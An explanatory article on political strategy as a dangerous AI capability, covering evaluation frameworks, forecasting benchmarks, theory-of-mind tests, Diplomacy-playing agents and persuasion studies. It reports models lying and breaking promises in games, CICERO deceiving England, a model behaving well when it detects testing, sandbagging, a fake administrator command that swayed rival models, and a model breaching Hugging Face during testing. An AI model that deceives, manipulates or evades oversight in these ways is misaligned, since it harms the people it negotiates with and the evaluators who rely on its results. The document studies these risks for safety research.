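# Political strategy as a dangerous capability of frontier AI models

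## What political strategy means as a dangerous capability, and who tests for it

In research on AI risk, political strategy is the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence among many other actors. Social modelling means predicting what people and groups believe, want and will do, including how they will react to the actor's moves. Party whips, lobbyists and diplomats use these skills in their jobs. Researchers worry that a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, could become good enough at political strategy to help someone seize power, or to gain power for itself.

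The category comes from a table of nine dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023). The paper has 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They argued that developers already test models for problems like bias and toxicity, and should now also test for capabilities that could contribute to extreme harm.

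A harm can count as "extreme" because of its size, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It can also count because of how badly it disrupts the social and political order. Shevlane and colleagues give the examples of a war between states, a significant erosion of public discourse, and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. This second criterion matters a lot for political strategy, because someone could take over a country without killing tens of thousands of people.

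The table lists political strategy alongside cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (its ability to escape and sustain copies of itself). Under the paper's definition, a model has this capability if it can do "the social modelling and planning necessary for an actor" to gain and use "political influence", "not just on a micro-level" but in settings with "multiple actors and rich social context". The definition does not specify whether the actor is a person who asks the model for advice or the model itself.

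### Getting a bill through a divided parliament

Several of the nine capabilities sound alike, so an example helps to distinguish them. In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, the government holds 46 and wants a housing law that opens land around the cities to building. The main opposition holds 38 and will vote no whatever happens. A farmers' party has 9 seats and a green party has 7, so either could give the bill a majority.

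The farmers ask for an exemption for farmland. If the government agrees, it gets to 55 votes, but six of its own members have promised their voters the full law and will vote against a weaker one. That leaves 49, and the bill fails. The greens want a cap on the number of new homes, and the finance minister would resign over that. A good whip might notice that the farmers also want a milk subsidy, which none of the six cares about, and offer them that in the spring budget. That works only if the farmers believe the money will come. The opposition leader may respond by offering the farmers cabinet seats after the next election.

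Persuasion is the skill of talking a wavering farmer into voting yes. Deception would be needed if the treasury already planned to cancel the subsidy and the government had to hide that from the farmers until after the vote. Long-horizon planning covers getting the bill through committee before the budget and preparing for the possibility that the committee chair falls ill. None of these skills is enough to work out that the exemption gains nine votes and loses six, find terms the other groups will accept, or predict the opposition's counter-offer. Those tasks require political strategy, and without it even a very persuasive negotiator could win over the farmers and still lose the vote.

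Political strategy overlaps somewhat with the other capabilities in the table. Deception includes predicting how a lie will affect a person, which involves some social modelling, and long-horizon planning includes adapting to adversaries. Political strategy is distinctive because many people are reacting to each other, and each deal changes what the others will accept.

A model can also be dangerous without having every relevant capability itself. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, but they note that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes fill a gap. For example, a persuasive minister with a limited understanding of coalitions could do the talking and leave the strategy to the model. A model that is unpersuasive in conversation therefore isn't necessarily politically harmless.

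### Capability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues call for dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model has a skill, and separate alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use that skill harmfully. Alignment evaluations check, for instance, whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems against human interests.

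Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. Good behaviour in tests doesn't change this classification, but it matters when deciding whether to release the model. To release it, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

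Putting capability first makes sense here because a model that can tell when it is being evaluated could behave well on purpose, as the paper warns. A model that is good at political strategy is good at predicting people, including its testers, so reassuring results on propensity are somewhat weaker evidence for this capability than for, say, chemistry.

An AI model's skill at political strategy could be dangerous through misuse or misalignment. A person who wanted power could get first-rate political advice from the model without having to recruit, pay or trust human staff. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could use the same skill to gain allies and authority where hacking would fail or attract attention.

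The rule is harder to apply to politics than to weapons. An expert can say roughly which steps stand between a novice and a pathogen, but there is no comparable list for taking over a government, and the outcome depends on courts, armies, newspapers and luck. Shevlane and colleagues exclude risks that depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, which they call structural risks, because testing a model reveals less about them. Political strategy is still in their table, since a person or an AI can use it deliberately. But it is probably the entry closest to being a structural risk, and we can't tell from a test score alone how much harm would follow.

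### What an evaluator can test

In practice, the capability has two parts. The first is predicting people and events, such as what a minister believes, whether a ceasefire will hold or how a party will respond to an offer. The second is getting others with their own aims to join an effort, stay in it and do what they agreed to do. Evaluators can test prediction with questions that have right answers, but testing cooperation requires other players, human or AI, who can refuse, bargain and defect.

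Shevlane and colleagues give only one example of a test for political strategy, which is whether a model scores highly in forecasting competitions about global affairs or political negotiations. This test is attractive because it produces a score that can be compared with those of superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts), and because nobody can leak the answers if the events are still in the future.

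But it covers only prediction, not cooperation, and the predictions are not quite the kind that strategy needs. A competition question might be whether the housing law will pass by June. A model that answers 40% may be well calibrated and still be no use to the whip, who needs to know whether the law will pass *if* the subsidy goes into the budget first. Strategy consists largely of comparing such conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if some other event or action occurs.

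A high score is thus some evidence for part of the capability. A low score probably doesn't rule the capability out. Planning around people does require predicting them, but many effective politicians would presumably do badly in a forecasting tournament, because the people they know well are the forty or so they work with.

### What developers and regulators did with the category

Google DeepMind was already building tests of manipulation when the 2023 paper came out. One was a game called "Make-me-say", in which a language model has to steer an unsuspecting human partner into saying a particular word. Mary Phuong, a coauthor of the paper, led that project. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) describes the wider set of tests the company had by then, which covered cybersecurity, persuasion, self-proliferation, self-improvement and a model's reasoning about itself.

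In the persuasion studies, one person talked with one model, which tried to persuade them to do something against their interests or otherwise unwise. The studies tested rapport building, covert manipulation, keeping up a set of falsehoods, and open rational persuasion, which closely match the table's entries for persuasion and deception. None of the tests Phuong described involved several parties with competing aims, even though she listed election interference and state influence operations among the possible harms. She acknowledged that the link between the tests and the threats was still "very rough", and that harder tests were needed before a result could justify drastic action.

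The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model needs special safeguards, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion risks to other channels. These are the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. They limit what customers may do with a model but don't measure how capable it is.

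OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit its new criteria for inclusion, an explanation the blogger Zvi quoted and criticised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable with the tools of about 2021) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Political harms can fail the last two criteria because people have always manipulated each other, the harms usually build slowly, and a bad government can sometimes be voted out.

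OpenAI's definition of severe harm may matter even more. It covers death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but not disruption of the political order, which the 2023 paper included as an alternative. A bloodless seizure of power would therefore count only if it caused enough economic damage. OpenAI also leaves political strategy out of its research categories, which are for risks it takes seriously but can't yet track properly, such as long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests).

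Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the change for its clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns. In August 2026 the company announced another rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traced the decision to a forthcoming model that might have reached the critical cyber threshold and to an unreleased one that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Constantin did not cite persuasion as a reason. Manipulation does appear in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations.

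In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. The current version, from April, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if, through its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, enough that it could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale.

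The company calls this threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent. It recommends the same level of security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as for its weapons and cyber thresholds. It argues against costlier security because harm from manipulation would arrive more slowly and society can defend itself. That seems reasonable for mass persuasion, but it is less reassuring when a small group quietly tries to influence a few dozen legislators, because society may not notice the threat.

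The wording also leaves a gap, because the threshold concerns what a model does to the people who interact with it. A model that drew up the milk-subsidy plan for the whip, and never exchanged a word with a farmer, would not have manipulated anyone. The testing has the same gap. A study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March measured people's attitudes before and after an intervention, compared AI conditions with a baseline without AI, and recorded both how effective the manipulation was and how inclined the model was to attempt it. The study treats capability and propensity more carefully than most developers do, but it measures effects on individual participants and does not examine coalitions.

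In the European Union, developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign up must always assess four risks, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means a strategic effort to distort what people think or do, aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", with tools such as persuasion, lies and messages tailored to the individual. Because it mentions decision-makers, this definition is closer to real politics than Google DeepMind's threshold. It would cover trying to manipulate the finance minister, but would not obviously cover choosing which party to approach.

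The code also comes closer than either company's framework to naming the capability. One appendix lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the model capabilities that might be sources of systemic risk, and another lists risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power among those developers should consider. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) complained that the code is too vague about democracy and mentions such risks only under manipulation. The complaint about vagueness holds up, but the second claim is not quite right, given the appendix entry on democratic processes. A developer could read these entries together and decide to test whether its model can build and maintain a coalition, or it could treat them as background and run only its persuasion studies.

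## Testing whether a model can predict people and events

A political strategist has to anticipate events, individual people and the public. Researchers use forecasting competitions to test how well language models predict events. For individual people, they use stories and games about what someone else knows or wants, and for the public, they have models answer surveys in the role of voters.

### Forecasting world events

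Many forecasting tests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives the housing law a 70% chance. If it passes, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and if it fails, the score is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the average score. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, while one who says 90% will average 0.25.

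*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 questions about the future, which software generates and regularly replaces. Half the questions in each round come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where the price of a bet works as a probability.

By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The top one, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute thinks market questions are in some ways a better test of judgment than data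 questions, which reward looking up many numbers.

Cassi's system searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. An evaluator who tests a model on its own will therefore probably underestimate how well a user could forecast with it. This difference may not last long, since Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

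Good Judgment disputed the parity claim in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams that discuss their forecasts do better. ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price on market questions, so an AI could do well on them by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself warned that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts grow less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

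In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. The superforecasters had also seen a market price, so seeing one gave the AI systems no advantage over them.

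Dominus also reports that ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools that tournament entries can use, score about 68 on the benchmark's index when they see the market price and only 51.5 when they don't. A constant forecast of 50% scores 50. This finding matters more for political strategy than the previous one, because a whip trying to predict whether six colleagues will rebel has no market price to consult.

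The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids some of these problems in its FutureEval tournaments. In the spring 2026 season, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions and could discuss them with each other. Bots answered the same questions without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on other questions.

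If an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals' probability. Zero means a tie. If the professionals' probability was 70%, a score of −20 means the bots' was about 57%, and −0.26 means it was 69.8%.

The bot team averaged −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, a gap Metaculus found highly significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the bots' average improved to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer. The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

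An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between people and bots, for the first time in summer 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). One win is weak evidence, because a Cup has only about fifty questions (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) and luck plays a large part. Still, the Cup, FutureEval and ForecastBench all suggest that the best human forecasters no longer have a large lead over AI, and I would be surprised if a new superforecaster round showed one.

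It's harder to say how much of this success is about politics. The Cup has included questions on who would win an election in Nepal and whether the US would attack Iran. Metaculus lists 17 categories for FutureEval, including politics, geopolitics and elections, but doesn't give the number of questions in each. One of its typical examples is how many cars Tesla will deliver. Only one of ForecastBench's five data sources, a database of armed conflict, is mainly about political events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises the relevance of both tests, citing questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. The headline scores therefore measure general forecasting skill, and a model could in principle score well while being mediocre at predicting politics.

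Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares human and AI forecasts about American democracy. In July, political scientists rated US democracy at 60 out of 100. Human forecasters on Metaculus predicted that the rating would fall to 51 by the end of the year, while the AI forecasters Mantic and FutureSearch predicted 56. A single rating can't show which forecasters are better, but a few dozen political questions of this kind would make a more useful test than chess ratings.

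Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides a recent human benchmark for elections. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Those scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was undecided at the time, but the superforecasters score better whichever party wins there. The comparison includes no AI system.

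### Forecasting what a move would do

AI systems seem weaker at the conditional forecasts that strategy depends on. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a condition. The experts he spoke to think AI has improved since then but still trails the top superforecasters. The institute expects better measurements within a few months.

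An accurate conditional forecast can mislead a strategist. Suppose there are ten bills like the housing law. The farmers' party already supports five of them, and only those five pass. The government attaches a milk subsidy to four of the bills the party supports and one it opposes. So 80% of the bills with a subsidy pass, against 20% of those without one, even though the subsidy changes nothing. A model that gives bills with a subsidy an 80% chance of passing would be right about bills of this kind but would give the whip bad advice about whether to add one. The whip needs a causal forecast, which predicts what adding the subsidy would do if everything else stayed the same.

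Causal forecasts are hard to score because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which several civilisations compete. They save a game at turn 60, change one thing, such as giving a civilisation 500 gold or turning it into a republic, and let the game continue. The model reads a report on the state of the game, is told what changed and forecasts what will follow.

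The first results are hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues report a small positive "intervention gain" for all nine models they compared. But in a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score rose from 0.169 on ordinary questions to 0.360 on questions about the switch to a republic, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Adding a dummy condition barely changed the score, so the conditional wording did not cause the rise. Lee and colleagues describe this part of their work as a demonstration rather than a proper benchmark. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas an opposition leader who hears about the milk subsidy will try to outbid it.

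### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to track what another person knows, wants or believes, even when the belief is false. Psychologists often test it with false-belief stories. In one that Kosinski gave to language models in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, reads the label. The model has to predict what she thinks is in the bag.

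In one test of whether a model can infer what people believe, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam would think the bag contained chocolate. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the story so that the bag was transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered chocolate. It was probably following the usual pattern of such stories without working out what Sam could know.

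Later models did much better on the standard tests. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 and other models with 1,907 people on false beliefs, irony, hints and similar tasks. GPT-4 did about as well as people or better on everything except faux pas, where a character says something hurtful without realising it. It did worse there mostly because it was too cautious to commit to whether the speaker had known. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly.

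In all these tests the model only observes. A strategist has to work out what someone believes and then choose what to tell them, and the game MindGames tests this more directly. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a persuader wants another player, the target, to choose proposal A from three on AI policy. The target dislikes fast AI development, likes public trust and at first prefers proposal C. The persuader can't lie but can choose which facts to reveal.

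If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader adds that B slows development and raises public trust, the target chooses B instead. The persuader therefore loses by revealing either nothing or everything.

The persuader's target was a simple program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. In one version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of those games, and human players won 22%. In the other version, the persuader had to find out by asking. People won 29% of those games. The model did significantly worse, and Moore and colleagues could not distinguish its result from chance.

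*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's newer model o3. It won 65% of games when it could see the target's state of mind and 6% when it couldn't. When it couldn't, it asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts, like a party whip who makes offers before finding out what people want.

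I would not take much comfort from the 6%. When people played the target, using values the researchers had assigned them, o3 succeeded 51% of the time without seeing those values, while human persuaders succeeded 34% of the time. People may reveal what they want without being asked, or respond to rhetoric that the program ignored. The 2026 paper suggests that the program may also have put o3 at a disadvantage by giving so few of the usual conversational cues. o3 also dates from April 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. An evaluator should test the current model on the harder version, where the target's values are hidden, because a high score on the story of Sam and her popcorn, or on MindGames with the answers visible, doesn't show that a model can work out what to ask.

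### Simulated voters

Campaigns also have to predict the behavior of people they will never meet. Simulated voters are voters with stated characteristics whose answers come from a language model instead of a survey. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote short first-person descriptions of real participants in a large American election survey, using each person's age, race, party and other traits. GPT-3 then filled in how that person voted. Its answers for the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections correlated at about 0.9 with the real votes.

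In the US, a person's party is nearly enough to predict their vote, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. The match was weaker among independents, who are often the people a campaign most wants to understand.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play survey participants and rate how warmly they felt towards political and social groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but they varied too little from one simulated person to another. The researchers then used the simulated answers to estimate how traits such as age were related to the ratings. Nearly half of these estimates differed significantly from the real survey's, and about a third of the ones that differed had the relationship in the wrong direction. ChatGPT's answers also changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or reused the same prompt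 a few months later.

A strategist mainly needs to know how a message would change voters' opinions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85. GPT-4 did just as well on experiments it could not have read about in training, so it was not simply remembering the results. But it tended to overestimate the effects.

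A model's predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still be far too large. Suppose three messages would raise a party's support by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the predictions rise exactly in step with the true effects, but every prediction is three times too large. A party that needs 5 more points would think that either the second or the third message could win it the election, when even the third would add only 3. The model still ranks the messages correctly, which may be enough for a campaign that only wants to know which leaflet to print. If the party had results from earlier experiments, it could also learn to divide the predictions by three.

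Giving the model more information about each person doesn't solve the problem. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave models detailed data about real people and compared these "twins" with the people themselves in 19 studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but simulated people with only basic demographic traits were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2, and the twins did worse on political topics than on social ones.

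TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that political campaigns were among the partners of Aaru, a start-up that simulates populations with AI agents. According to Semafor, Aaru closely predicted the result of a Democratic primary in New York in 2024, but then wrongly showed Kamala Harris narrowly ahead in that year's presidential election. Many ordinary polls made the same mistake, and two elections are too few to judge the method. These elections also tested only whether Aaru could predict votes, while a campaign choosing between messages needs to know what would change voters' minds.

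## Testing negotiation, alliances and persuasion

A strategist who correctly predicts what others will do still has to get them to cooperate. Researchers test this ability mostly with games in which players bargain, form alliances and lie. They also run experiments in which a model tries to change real people's minds.

### Why researchers use Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players each control a country and compete for 34 supply centres, which let them keep armies and fleets. A player wins by capturing 18 centres. In the full-press version, players exchange private messages before each turn, then submit their orders simultaneously.

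All units are equally strong, so an army can't push another out of a province without support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. That makes it hard to advance without allies, but nothing forces an ally to keep a promise. Suppose England promises to help France attack Belgium. England's fleet could instead move into Brest while the French army is away, and France would find out only when everyone's orders were revealed. To do well, players have to work out what the others want, offer it to them and judge whether they will keep their word, much as the whip does with the farmers' party.

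### How CICERO plays

Meta's CICERO (2022) was the first AI to reach human level in full-press Diplomacy. It combines a fairly small language model that writes the messages with a planning program that chooses the moves (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Meta trained it on games from the website webDiplomacy, about 40,000 of which included messages.

CICERO starts each turn by predicting what the other players will do. It estimates how often people make each move in that position after that conversation, then shifts the estimate towards moves that would benefit the player. The weight it gives to a move *a* is

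τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would make the move, Q(a) is how much the move is worth to the player, and λ controls how closely the prediction sticks to human habits. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

Suppose people in England's position who have promised to withdraw do so 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but attacking is worth 0.2 more than withdrawing. The predicted chance of an attack is 23% with λ = 1 and 65% with λ = 0.1. Because the value of each move depends on what the other players do, CICERO repeats the calculation until its predictions for the players are consistent with one another.

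Next, CICERO chooses the move that does best against these predictions, slightly favoring moves that fit what it has already said. In one example, it plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If England answers angrily, CICERO predicts an attack, sends its fleet against Edinburgh and leaves its armies on the coast to defend. If England also demands that France move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

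The language model then writes messages to fit the plan. It receives the move CICERO plans to make and a move for the recipient that would help CICERO and that the recipient might plausibly accept. Finally, filters remove nonsense, messages that contradict the plan, and messages that would hurt CICERO's position, such as those revealing to an opponent where CICERO is about to attack. CICERO recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

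Meta entered CICERO anonymously in 40 games in an online Diplomacy league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Those percentages are shares of each game's total score, so an equal share for seven players would be 14.3%. CICERO's 25.8% was about 1.8 times that. It was more than double the human average partly because CICERO's gains lowered its opponents' scores, leaving the other six players an average of 12.4% each.

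When a game reaches its turn limit, the scores depend on how many centres each player holds. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a common rule in online Diplomacy, a player's share is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If five surviving players hold 12, 8, 6, 5 and 3 centres, the leader gets 144/278, or 52%, of the score despite holding 35% of the centres.

### Whether CICERO won by talking

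Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park and colleagues dispute this in *AI Deception* (2024). In one of their examples, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone moved there, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise.

CICERO's design explains some of its broken promises. It can make a promise that matches its plan, then change the plan a few messages later without telling the other player. That doesn't explain the North Sea case very well, since the promise to England came after the deal with Germany. One of CICERO's safeguards was a filter for messages that contradict its plan, but in one test it caught only 65% of them. "Largely honest" may be a fair description of CICERO's average message, but not of its promise to England.

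*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much messages helped CICERO win, using 180 games between seven copies of CICERO, three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. With the best type of message, they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than with random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. But messages may matter less between copies of the same program than between people, because the copies already predict each other well.

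Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran about two dozen games with people. They recorded each player's plans before the players talked, then compared those plans with the final orders. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea but went to Sweden after England suggested it, they counted that as successful persuasion. CICERO won nearly every game, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was an AI.

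CICERO's victories are therefore weak evidence of political skill. It could win with excellent tactics and adequate messages because a program can calculate the value of a move in Diplomacy, but nobody has such a program for parliament. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that CICERO considered only how its messages would affect the current turn, not how they would affect relationships later in the game. A whip who negotiated like that might get the housing law passed but leave the farmers unwilling to discuss the next bill.

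### General-purpose models in Diplomacy

CICERO can only play Diplomacy, so its results are weak evidence about the models that people might ask for political advice. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the game without special training. Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model.

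The score adds the number of years a model survives, the supply centres it holds at the end and a bonus for winning early. Surviving to the last year is worth 25 points, so a player who finishes with 16 centres but doesn't win scores 41. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6, and the weakest model averaged 29.4. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

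Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which is well within chance (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 kept such good relations with the other players that it was reluctant to take their territory. But with only 20 games per model, the change in its lead could also be luck.

The models also broke many promises. In a smaller sample of games, GPT-4o judged whether four models kept their promises. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of them and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. Some were probably broken by mistake, since promises to support another player's unit were among the most frequently broken and the models often got support orders wrong. An evaluator who wants to measure betrayal has to separate deliberately broken promises from failed attempts to keep them.

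The prompt made a large difference. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the basic instructions and 9 of 10 when told to attack much more aggressively. A model that does badly with one prompt may therefore be much more capable than it looks.

AI opponents can also make a model look more persuasive than it is. In another experiment, the model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile players, all controlled by the small model Mistral-Small. Lying worked 11% of the time. Sending a fake administrator's command that told the recipient to obey worked 31% of the time, though it would not work on a human politician.

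Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared how people and models negotiate. They counted eight tactics in messages from human games, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. Players who used each tactic more tended to gain more supply centres, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. This doesn't prove the tactics worked, because players who are doing well may have more to offer and more people to talk to.

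Li and colleagues then took 1,000 exchanges from these games and had three small models write the next reply. The models used a different mix of tactics from the human players, and all three offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts less than the humans did. Training them on messages from successful players brought their mix of tactics closer to the human one. But the models did not play whole games, so nobody knows whether sounding more human would have helped them win. Such small models are also a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

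### Lying and detecting lies

In social deduction games, some players hide their role and the others try to identify them by talking. The first group has to lie convincingly, while the second has to notice when someone is lying. A politician can be good at one of these skills and bad at the other, but a single win rate may not distinguish between them.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would lie in an adaptation of the game Secret Hitler. They wrote a transcript of six rounds of play and told the model that it was the secret leader of one team. The other players then demanded to know which team it was on, and a truthful answer would probably lose it the game. The rules included a law against lying, but the next president could pardon anyone who broke it.

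All 38 models lied at least once. In a version with snails and slugs in place of the political teams, all six models tested also lied at least once. Since each model had between 2 and 30 attempts, these results don't show how often a typical model lies. The game is also about lying, and the lie was the obvious way to win.

This experiment is better evidence of models' propensity to deceive than of their skill at it. It shows that models will lie about their role when a game rewards it, but there were no live opponents, so it can't show whether the lies would have worked. It also doesn't show whether the models could spot someone else's lie. To test that, an evaluator could give the model an honest role in a full game and compare how often it identifies the hidden players with the rate expected from guessing.

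A model may be able to avoid being fooled without recognising individual lies. CICERO estimated whether a player would benefit from breaking a promise, and never judged whether the message itself was deceptive. A party whip might do the same when deciding whether to trust the farmers.

### Persuading real people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who could choose the issues, prepare in advance and earn bonuses, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

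Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more and faster. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was saying something inaccurate.

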